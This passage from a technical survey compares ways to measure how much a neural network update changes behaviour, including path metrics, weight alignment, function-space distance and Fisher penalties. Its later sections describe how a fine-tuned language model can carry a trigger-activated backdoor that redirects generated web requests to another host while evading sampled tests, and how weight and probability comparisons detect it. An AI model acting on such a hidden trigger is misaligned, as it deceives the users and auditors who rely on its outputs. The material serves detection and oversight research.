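where $x_p$ is the input at the start of path $p$ (or 1 for a bias path), and $a_p$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The absolute-value network, $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, has path products 1 and −1. At $x = -3$ only the second path is active, and the output is $(-3)(-1) = 3$.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced the path norm, which measures a network's size by the products of the weights along each path from input to output. Its simplest version is the sum of the products' absolute values, $\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1$. They reasoned that if no strong path leads out of a unit, the weights going into it hardly matter. A unit with an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of zero adds nothing to the path norm but a great deal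 to the ordinary norm.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) states that the path norm is also the minimum, over all unit-by-unit rescalings, of a more familiar measure. That measure is the product, across layers, of the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any unit in each layer. For example, when the absolute-value network has inner weights $(1, -1000)$ and outer weights $(1, 0.001)$, the product is $1000 \times 1.001 = 1001$. Rescaling the second unit so that its inner weight is −1 and its outer weight is 1 reduces the product to $1 \times 2 = 2$, which is the path norm of both versions.

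The path metric is the same idea applied to a pair of networks:

$$d(\theta, \theta') = \|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

Because neither vector changes when we rescale its network, the path metric is invariant under separate rescaling. These are its values in the two-weight network:

| Change | Raw distance | Largest proportional change in a weight | Path metric | Effect on the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
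| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | output becomes zero |
| (1000, 0.001) to (1000, 0) | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | output becomes zero |
| (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) | 999 | 999 | 0 | none |

### A limit on the change in output

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that the path metric limits behavioral change. If no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, then for every input $x$,

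$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\,\|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

The first factor on the right is the larger of 1 and the largest absolute value in the input. In the second row of the table, the theorem's bound on the change in output at $x = 5$ is 5, and the output falls from 5 to 0. For every architecture that the theorem covers, some pair of networks reaches the bound exactly.

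The proof is short if the same units are active in both networks. The activation factors $a_p$ are then the same, so the two outputs differ by

$$\sum_p a_p\, x_p\, \big(\Phi_p(\theta) - \Phi_p(\theta')\big).$$

Since each $a_p$ is 0 or 1, the absolute value of this sum is at most $\max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)$ times the path metric.

But an update can switch units on or off. The full proof therefore moves the weights gradually from $\theta$ at $t = 0$ to $\theta'$ at $t = 1$, along the curve

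$$\theta_i(t) = \mathrm{sgn}(\theta_i)\,|\theta_i|^{1-t}\,|\theta_i'|^{t}.$$

(This assumes nonzero weights, and the general case follows by continuity.) For a given input, the set of active units changes only finitely many times along the curve. The short argument applies between these changes, and summing over the intervals bounds the change in output by the total distance that the path products travel.

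The choice of curve keeps that total small. Along this curve, each path product either only rises or only falls, so the distance it travels equals the difference between its starting and final values. For example, if the weights on a path go from $(2, 4)$ to $(1, 2)$, the product is 8 at the start, 4 halfway and 2 at the end, so it travels $4 + 2 = 6$, the difference between 8 and 2. A straight line between the weights does not always have this property. Between $(1000, 0.001)$ and $(0.001, 1000)$, the product on the straight line starts and ends at 1 but climbs to about 250,000 in the middle.

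### Why the signs matter

The curve in the proof can't take a weight from positive to negative, and the theorem is false without the condition on signs. Gonon and colleagues give a two-weight counterexample in which the weights $(1, 1)$ compute $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $(-1, -1)$ compute $-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$. Both path products are 1, so the path metric is zero, but the outputs are 1 and 0 at $x = 1$, and 0 and −1 at $x = -1$. A safety rule that checked only the path metric would allow one network to replace the other.

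The signs of the weights are easy to check, and positive rescaling never changes them, so the check is invariant under separate rescaling. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) discusses a representation that combines the path products with these signs for this kind of analysis.

Removing weights or rounding them to a coarser grid never flips a sign. A training step doesn't either if it is small enough relative to the weight closest to zero. A network with millions of weights usually has some very close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning will probably flip a few signs.

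In an appendix, Gonon and colleagues use a construction that can handle these cases. It creates an intermediate network by copying the updated one and setting every weight that flipped sign to zero. The theorem applies to both steps, from the old network to the intermediate one and from there to the updated one, so the sum of the two path metrics limits the total change. In the counterexample, the intermediate network is $(0, 0)$ and the sum is $1 + 1 = 2$. The outputs differ by at most 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, so the limit is valid but loose.

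### Computing the metric

A deep network has too many paths to list. One with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has about 30,000 weights but 100 million paths.

The path norm avoids this problem. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network, then adds up the products. A single forward pass can compute this sum if every weight is replaced with its absolute value, the input is all ones, and the outputs are added together. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended the method to networks with biases, skip connections (which let a signal bypass some layers) and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*. They show that the usual formula is wrong for max-pooling unless one first replaces the maximum with a sum.

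Two forward passes, one for each network, give a lower limit on the path metric:

$$\big|\,\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1 - \|\Phi(\theta')\|_1\,\big| \le \|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

The two sides are equal when the weights keep their signs and no path product grows in absolute value. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero to make a network smaller, meets this condition. So does rounding every weight toward zero. Rounding every weight away from zero meets the condition with the two networks exchanged.

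Rounding weights to the nearest grid point and fine-tuning both move some weights up and others down. The two-pass calculation then gives only a lower limit on the path metric, but a safety cap needs an upper limit. Suppose an update changes the absolute-value network into $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 0\cdot\mathrm{relu}(-x)$. The path products go from $(1, -1)$ to $(2, 0)$, so the path metric is 2. But both networks have a path norm of 2, so the two-pass calculation gives zero, even though the updated network outputs zero for every negative input.

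### The pruning test

Gonon and colleagues tested the idea on pruning, where the calculation is exact. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Their alternative, path-magnitude pruning, scores each weight by how much the path norm falls when that weight is set to zero. This drop equals the sum of the absolute products of all paths through the weight. Removing a set of weights then changes the output on any input $x$ by at most $\max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)$ times their total score.

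For example, consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.001\,\mathrm{relu}(-1000x) + 0.01\,\mathrm{relu}(x).$$

Ordinary magnitude pruning removes the 0.001 weight first, and the network loses its response to every negative input. The weights in the three units have path scores of 1, 1 and 0.01, so path-magnitude pruning removes a weight from the third unit and barely changes the function.

The experiment used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, trained on ImageNet. After training, Gonon and colleagues removed a fixed share of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. In some runs they first rescaled the trained network, multiplying channels by 1, 128 or 4,096 at random and compensating in the next layer. The figures are the percentage of test images classified correctly, compared with 67.7 for the unpruned network:

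| Weights removed | Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | Magnitude, without rescaling | Magnitude, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

Rescaling ruined magnitude pruning at the higher pruning levels and had no effect on path-magnitude pruning. Without rescaling, however, ordinary magnitude pruning was slightly better at every level. This supports the defenders of raw measures, who argue that extreme rescalings rarely arise in normal training. The experiment doesn't test how tight the theorem's bound is, because the networks were retrained after pruning and the bound covers only the immediate change.

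A single automatic differentiation of the path norm scores every weight. This took 32 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for scoring by magnitude alone and 3.6 milliseconds for running the network on one image.

A third method scores each weight by half its squared size times the curvature of the loss in its direction. In theory, rescaling does not change this score either, because the factors cancel. In practice, the full Hessian is too large to compute, so the method estimates the curvatures using a random vector. The estimate includes terms from other weights, which scale differently, and Gonon and colleagues found that it was not invariant in any of their experiments. A regulator would therefore need to check that the code is invariant, as well as the formula.

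### How loose the limit can be

The theorem has to hold even when every path is active and all their changes add up in the same direction, but real networks rely heavily on cancellation. The function $1000\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 999\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is just $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, but its path norm is 1,999. Changing the two outer weights to 1,100 and −1,099 leaves the function unchanged but gives a path metric of 200, because the metric is invariant to rescaling but not to every other way of rewriting a function.

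This effect is enormous in large networks. Gonon and colleagues (2023) computed the path norms of standard pretrained image classifiers to test a bound on the generalization gap. The bound would have been informative for ResNet-18 if the path norm were about 10 or less. The path norm was $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and for deeper ResNets it was too large for the computer's number format.

The same number makes the path metric theorem uninformative for many updates to this network. Shrinking the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.1 percent changes every class score by 0.1 percent, but the path metric between the old and new parameters is about $10^{27}$ because every path passes through that layer. A cap on the path metric loose enough to allow this harmless update would also allow almost any other update.

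Several approaches might tighten the limit. Repeated pruning lowered the path norm of ResNet-18 to about $10^{17}$, and the pruned network was more accurate than the original for the first 11 of 19 rounds. The square root of the sum of the squared path products is only 250 for the original network, but the theorem doesn't hold with that norm on the right-hand side. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) builds a norm from a selected set of paths and finds that the resulting limit tracks the generalization gap much better than limits from other norms. Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging over likely inputs instead of covering every possible one. That would probably give much smaller numbers, but it would require specifying which inputs are likely, and the guarantee would no longer cover unusual ones.

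### Converting both networks to a standard form

We can also choose one representative from each family of rescaled networks and measure ordinary distance between the representatives. A common choice is to rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and multiply its outgoing weights by the original length. Both copies of the two-weight network then become $(1, 1)$, and the fatal update takes either of them to $(1, 0)$. Because we convert each network separately, the distance stays the same even if the two networks are rescaled by different factors.

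Gonon and colleagues prove a link between this distance and the path metric. Let $N(\theta)$ be the network after rescaling each hidden unit so that the absolute values of its incoming weights and bias add up to 1. Then

$$\|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1 \le \big(W^2 + m\,LW\big)\,\|N(\theta) - N(\theta')\|_\infty,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $W$ is the width and $m$ is the smaller of the two path norms. We can compute everything on the right, so this gives an upper limit where the two forward passes give only a lower one. For ResNet-18, however, $m$ would be around $10^{30}$ unless the update greatly reduced the path norm. The limit would be useful only if the largest weight change in standard form were smaller than about $10^{-30}$, which is far below the precision of the numbers that store the weights.

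Standard forms can also exaggerate changes in weak units. The functions $\mathrm{relu}(0.000001x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-0.000001x)$ are both nearly zero on ordinary inputs, but their weights in standard form are $(1, 0.000001)$ and $(-1, 0.000001)$, which are a distance of 2 apart.

Neither the standard form nor the path metric accounts for reordered units. The earlier example $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 1\,\mathrm{relu}(-3x)$ has path products $(2, -3)$. Swapping the units gives $(-3, 2)$, so the path metric between the two versions is 10 even though they compute the same function. The path norm is 5 for both, because it adds up the absolute values of the products, and their order doesn't affect the sum.

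Sorting units by some property, such as the size of their weights, before comparing two networks can make the distance unstable. If two units have sizes 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny update can reverse their order and make the distance jump. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) identifies this instability as the main weakness of existing orderings. Its method instead normalizes the weights, records which inputs in a sample activate each unit, and finds the one-to-one matching between two networks' units that makes these records as similar as possible. The matching depends on the sample, so the method gives up part of the advantage of working from the weights alone. A unit's outgoing weights also don't affect when it is active, so matched units may still contribute differently to the output.

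Miyagawa describes earlier work that normalized hidden units and matched their order across networks before studying flat regions and the paths between solutions. The results suggested that meaningful geometric structure appears only after both steps.

### Searching for the closest equivalent copies

A more general approach is to try every equivalent version of both networks and report the smallest distance between any two:

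$$\inf_{\tilde\theta \sim \theta,\ \tilde\theta' \sim \theta'} \|\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta'\|.$$

The smallest distance between rescaled versions of two networks is invariant by construction, but Gonon and colleagues note that it may be hard to compute. A worse problem is that, under rescaling, this distance can be zero for networks that compute different functions. Compare the weights $(1, 1)$, which compute $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, with $(1, 0)$, which always output zero. Multiplying the first weight of each by a million and dividing the second by a million gives $(10^6, 10^{-6})$ and $(10^6, 0)$, which are only a millionth apart. Larger factors bring them as close as we like, so the smallest distance is zero. The same happens to any two ReLU networks that differ in only one layer, because we can shrink that layer in both.

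Minimizing raw distance over rescalings therefore assigns a size of zero to a harmful update. Reorderings and rotations don't cause this problem, because applying the same one to both networks leaves the L2 distance unchanged. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* avoids the problem by minimizing the KL divergence between two probability distributions over weights, which can't be shrunk by applying the same rescaling to both. It uses this divergence because the one between distributions of path products has no convenient formula, since each path product multiplies several weights and the path products depend on one another.

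### Aligning transformers

The path metric theorem covers many image classifiers but not current language models. Gonon and colleagues exclude attention, and the theorem's networks use only ReLU, max-pooling or no activation function, so it also doesn't cover the SiLU in most language models' MLPs. To compare transformers in weight space, researchers instead try to align them, using rotations and other weight changes that preserve each model's function.

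The misalignment between independently trained models can be as large as chance would make it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random weights. For each pair, a single batch of activations was used to find the rotation that best mapped one model's residual stream onto the other's. These rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features, was trained on one copy and did worse on another than predicting the average activation would. After the rotation, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

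Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned the weights themselves, in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Their starting point was weight matching, which looks for the equivalent version of one model that is closest to the other. It has three steps:

1. Find the rotation of the residual stream that brings the weights closest together, which has an exact formula.
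2. Pair up the attention heads by comparing the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, which the symmetries inside a head leave unchanged.
3. Reorder the MLP's hidden units to make the weights as similar as possible.

Li and Shen judged an alignment by averaging the two models' weights in varying proportions. The loss barrier is how far the loss of the worst mixture exceeds the average loss of the two original models. They compared weight matching with transformations trained directly to lower the loss of the mixtures:

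| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Trained, one model transformed | Trained, both transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, which tries to minimize distance, raised the barrier slightly in all three cases, while the trained transformations removed most of it. For larger models, transforming both models lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B and from 8.10 to 1.53 for OLMo-7B. So these models have equivalent versions that mix well, but searching for the shortest distance didn't find them. This is evidence against using the smallest distance between equivalent copies as a measure of behavioral change.

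Transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one. Li and Shen prove that any two separate transformations are equivalent to one relative transformation of the second model, followed by a shared transformation that doesn't affect what mixtures of the models compute. The lower barriers found by transforming both must therefore come from an easier search. So the result depends on the search method, and a better method might find a closer match.

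The training requires text and a lot of compute, both of which a weight distance was supposed to avoid. For the largest models, it took about a day on four GPUs. The text was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On WikiText, mixtures close to either Pythia-6.9B model had a perplexity of about 10, better than the original models' 13, probably because the search had fitted the mixtures to WikiText as well as aligning the models.

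Good performance on WikiText also didn't carry over to other tasks. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9 percent, while a mixture scored 35.5 percent without alignment and 64.4 percent with both models transformed. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, the scores in the same order were 71.0, 54.4 and 56.4 percent, so the aligned mixture did only slightly better than guessing.

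## The case for measuring change in outputs

Aligning two language models so they can be compared in weight space can take sample text and a lot of compute. Anyone with that text and compute could instead run both models on the text and compare their outputs. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) gives the basic argument that it makes more sense to measure the distance between the distributions that two parameter settings produce, because the parameter vector isn't the main quantity of interest.

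### Distance between functions

To define such a distance, we choose a distribution of inputs $x$ and a rule $\rho$ for comparing two outputs. Function-space distance is the average difference,

$$D(\theta, \theta') = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\rho(f_\theta(x), f_{\theta'}(x))\big],$$

which is the general form in Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*. For real-valued outputs, $\rho$ is usually the squared difference, and the square root of the average is the L2 function distance:

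$$\|f_\theta - f_{\theta'}\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)|^2}.$$

For outputs that are probabilities, the usual choice is KL divergence.

Both versions are unchanged by every symmetry. If $T$ and $T'$ preserve the function, then $f_{T\theta}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ and $f_{T'\theta'}(x) = f_{\theta'}(x)$ for every $x$, so $D(T\theta, T'\theta') = D(\theta, \theta')$. This holds for separate rescaling, reordering and rotation, and for any other way of rewriting the same function, so there is no need to list the symmetries first.

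In the two-weight network, with inputs 1 and −1 equally common, the updates from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and from $(1000, 0.001)$ to $(1000, 0)$ both have an L2 function distance of 0.71. The distance between $(1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$ is zero because they compute the same function. The function distance is also zero for the harmless rewriting of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, for which the path metric was 200.

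KL divergence is convenient for language models because the divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, along text that the first model generates. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, say this is a large part of why KL has remained the default. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares eight instruction-tuned models on 10,000 prompts using the probabilities they assign to text.

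Another drawback of KL is that it is infinite if the first model can produce a token to which the second gives zero probability. This happens easily when sampling is limited to each model's 20 most likely tokens. Price and colleagues prefer total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. If it is 0.01 on some prompt, the chance of a refusal, or of any other yes-or-no property of the answer, differs by at most one percentage point.

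Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

Small per-token divergences add up over a long answer. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of up to 0.5.

Outputs can also differ between models with identical weights. Price and colleagues ran the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The parameter distance was zero, but they estimated the total variation between the programs' distributions of 500-token responses to one prompt at 0.586. About half of this came from responses containing a token that one program had excluded. When they rescored the same responses in batches of a different size, the estimate fell to 0.363 or 0.423. Measuring an update's effect on outputs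 therefore requires keeping the serving setup constant and knowing how much outputs vary with unchanged weights.

### An early direct comparison

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, tested whether weight distance could stand in for function distance during ordinary training. They trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, the small image dataset. They then compared the L2 distance between weights with the L2 distance between output probabilities at three scales (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

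| Networks compared | How the two distances were related |
|---|---|
| Before and after one update | positively late in training, less so early on |
| One epoch and the next | negatively for most of training |
| Starting weights and current weights | clearly and positively, but the relationship changed during training |

Early in training, a given weight change usually produced a larger change in the function than it did later. The ratio between the two changes stabilized around epoch 60, when the test error stopped improving, although the network's weights and outputs kept changing. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent positive correlation between distance in weights and distance in function. Removing batch normalization and weight decay altered some of the trends, but the ratio still changed during training. A network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly.

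They also trained three networks from different random weights on 5,000 of the images. The weights started far apart and moved farther apart, while the outputs started nearly the same, followed almost the same path early in training and separated only later. All three networks fitted the training images perfectly and classified about half of the test images correctly.

These were small image classifiers, so we can't use the results to predict the ratio in a language model. Raw distance performed best in the comparison with the starting weights, which is also the comparison most like capping a model's distance from an approved version. Even there, the same weight distance corresponded to different amounts of functional change at different stages of training.

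Only a few hundred images were usually needed to estimate the function distance to within a few percent, although the distance between epochs needed nearly 1,000.

### The Fisher quadratic form

For a small update, calculus gives the KL divergence from the weights at the starting point. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ for some input. Expanding to second order in the weight change $\Delta$,

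$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx -\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta]\,\Delta,$$

where the averages are over outputs drawn from the model. The first term vanishes because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Differentiating this identity again shows that $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta\, \nabla \log p_\theta^\top]$. Averaged over inputs, this is the Fisher information matrix, $F$, and therefore

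$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta.$$

The right-hand side is the Fisher quadratic form. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic term, so their order does not matter for small steps. For real-valued outputs, *On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks* (Toussaint, 2002) derives a similar measure of weight changes from products of the outputs' derivatives.

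To try this on the two-weight network, suppose the input is always 1 and the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. For positive weights,

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2 \\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$, this matrix equals the Hessian of the squared-error loss. It therefore gives the same values as before for subtracting 0.001 from the second weight, 0.0000005 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second. Both match the true divergence.

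Rescaling changes $F$ as it does the Hessian, so the factors again cancel for matched steps, and shared rescaling leaves the form unchanged. A similar cancellation holds for any fixed linear transformation, including the rotations and matrix insertions in transformers. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for smooth one-to-one changes of coordinates. That version requires transforming the step by the matrix of derivatives, which gives the actual move exactly only if the coordinate change is linear, apart from a constant shift.

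The Fisher form fails for large moves, including moves to an equivalent copy. At $(1, 1)$, where every entry of $F$ is 1, the estimate is half the square of the sum of the two weight changes:

| Update from (1, 1) to | Fisher estimate | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1/1.01) | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0 |
| (1000, 0.001) | about 498,000 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three moves run along the orbit, so they don't change the function. The estimate is nearly right for the smallest move but far off for the largest, so the Fisher form isn't invariant under separate rescaling.

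The error in the last row is more dangerous. The update leaves a network that outputs zero, but the estimated change is zero because the step starts out in a direction that doesn't change the function. Garg and colleagues write that steps with a small Fisher norm cause small output changes regardless of their ordinary length. This example shows that the claim holds only for steps short enough for the second-order approximation to work. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) states this limit more carefully, describing its approximations as meaningful only around the starting weights.

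### Fisher-weighted penalties

The best-known use of the Fisher matrix as a distance comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, EWC trains on task B with a penalty for moving away from the old weights $\theta_A$:

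$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix computed on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring attached to each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that affect task A's outputs most. Computing the penalty while training on task B requires no data from task A.

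EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. At $(1, 1)$ both diagonal entries are 1, so the penalty is the squared raw distance times a constant. For the harmless move to $(2, 0.5)$, the diagonal estimate is 0.625, five times the full Fisher estimate.

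Shared elementwise rescaling leaves the diagonal estimate unchanged, but rotating the coordinates can change it. For the step $(1, -1)$ from $(1, 1)$, the diagonal estimate is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 0, and the step lies along the second axis, so the estimate drops to 0. An EWC penalty on a transformer would therefore depend on the arbitrary orientation of its residual stream.

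Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) shows that with more than two tasks, EWC's separate penalties might count the data from earlier tasks twice. Many programs also compute the Fisher matrix from the dataset's labels instead of outputs drawn from the model. Dhawan and colleagues warn that this "empirical Fisher" is less well justified and can behave differently.

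Benjamin and colleagues tested a direct penalty on output changes by training a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They stored 1,024 old examples with the network's original outputs on them, and penalized changes to those outputs. This preserved the first task better than EWC did, and better than retraining on the same stored examples. Synaptic Intelligence, another penalty on weight changes, preserved it better than the output penalty did. The output penalty used less memory than either weight penalty, since EWC's stored weights and Fisher entries for this network take up as much space as 1,465 digit images.

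### Approximating the distance without the old data

Dhawan and colleagues wanted a measure as accurate as comparing outputs but, like EWC, usable without keeping the old data. They blame EWC's poor results mainly on its second-order approximation, which performed badly in several of their examples even when computed exactly. The approximation in effect treats the network as a linear function of its weights, ignoring how changes in successive layers multiply.

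Their alternative keeps those products and simplifies only the activation functions. It assumes that each ReLU unit stays on or off for a given input, as in the old network, and passes the change in the signal from layer to layer. With input 1, the two-weight network's estimated change in output is

$$(w_2' - w_2)\,w_1 + w_2'\,(w_1' - w_1) = w_1'w_2' - w_1w_2.$$

This estimate is exact for both moves where the Fisher form fails. It gives an output change of 0 for the move to $(1000, 0.001)$ and −1 for the move to $(2, 0)$. It fails when an update switches a unit on or off. If the weights go from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, the estimated new output is −1, but the true output is 0.

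Dhawan and colleagues avoid storing the old inputs by recording their mean and covariance, along with how often each unit is active. They then simulate inputs from these statistics and randomly switch units on and off at the recorded rates. On a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, their method averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 63.1 percent for EWC. On a harder sequence of image tasks, the best version that stored no examples reached 77.8 percent, versus 71.6 percent for EWC and 78.3 percent for a version that used stored images.

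The estimates also tracked the true function distance better than a linear approximation in the weights did, and the advantage grew with depth. However, these were small ReLU networks, and the average activity of each unit carries little information about unusual inputs.

An auditor who has both models and suitable test inputs can run the models on those inputs and measure the distance between their outputs directly, without any of these approximations. The approximations are useful mainly when the old data are unavailable, or when training requires a penalty that can be computed at every step.

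### Inputs that nobody tests

The main objection to function-space distance is that it covers only the inputs used to measure it. Suppose an update behaves exactly like the old model except when a certain phrase appears, which happens in one prompt out of a million. The probability that a random sample of 100,000 prompts contains no such prompt is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905.$$

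The test therefore misses the change about 90 percent of the time. It would need about three million prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including the phrase. If an attacker chose a secret, unlikely phrase, ordinary prompts might never contain it, and a larger sample would hardly help.

This is consistent with Benjamin and colleagues' finding that a few hundred examples are enough, because they were estimating an average, and a rare change barely affects an average. Even if the phrase changes the answer by 10 nats, the average over all prompts is only 0.00001 nats, so the exact average, even from testing every prompt, would look like no change.

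The Fisher form and the penalties based on it have the same problem, because the Fisher matrix also depends on the choice of inputs. In the network $\mathrm{relu}(x) + 0\cdot\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, the outer weight of the second unit has a Fisher entry of zero if all the test inputs are positive. A Fisher-weighted penalty on that weight would then be zero however much the weight changed.

#### Reading a backdoor from the weights

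A backdoor is behavior that a secret trigger activates. The weights contain it whether or not anyone uses the trigger, so they may reveal something that sampled answers don't. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small open language model. Bulut fine-tuned copies of the model to write code for web requests, training some to send the requests to a different host whenever the prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial". Typically, a host name ending in ".test" became one ending in ".invalid".

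Every backdoored model in the results followed its hidden rule on at least 95 percent of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, at most 2 percent of answers followed any hidden rule, so someone reading ordinary answers would have seen almost nothing wrong.

A fixed script compared the old and new weights without running any text through either model. It worked out which tokens the weight changes would make the model favor and listed them on one page. One backdoored model's page showed that the update pushed the model toward "invalid" where it was about to write "test", an effect found in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models. GPT-6 Astra read each page with a short description of what the update was supposed to do, and flagged updates that seemed to have some other effect relevant to security.

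Bulut also gave the same reader a different page, made by running both models on six ordinary coding tasks without the trigger. It listed the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. These are the numbers of models flagged:

| Models | Page from the weights | Page from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fully fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
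| Clean, fully fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |

LoRA adapters are small added matrices that people train instead of changing all of a model's weights.

The reader flagged 40 fully fine-tuned models from their weights and correctly described the change in each. This is good evidence that weights can expose a rule that doesn't show up in ordinary sampled answers. But it doesn't support using raw distance to measure behavioral change, because the page left out the size of the weight change. The tokens that the change favored revealed the backdoor.

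The output probabilities did at least as well, even without the trigger. The backdoor had made "invalid" more likely at the end of a host name, though usually not likely enough for the model to write it. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal changes that reading the answers would miss. However, all six tasks involved web requests, so they included the place where the rule acts, and a comparison on unrelated text might have revealed nothing.

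Neither method is a general backdoor detector. The weight page never exposed a backdoor that changed one character of the host name (0 of 12), and it exposed only 2 of 16 harmful updates whose types another language model had proposed. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

### Average and worst-case change

A small average KL divergence limits how common large changes can be. KL divergence is never negative, so if it averages 0.01 nats per prompt, at most 1 percent of prompts can have a divergence of 1 nat or more. But this limit applies only to the distribution of prompts in the test. A user who wants a harmful answer can send a high-divergence prompt every time, which is one reason an average KL check is a weak approval gate on its own.

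Worst-case distance takes the maximum over a set of inputs instead:

$$D_{\max}(\theta, \theta') = \max_{x \in X}\, \rho(f_\theta(x), f_{\theta'}(x)).$$

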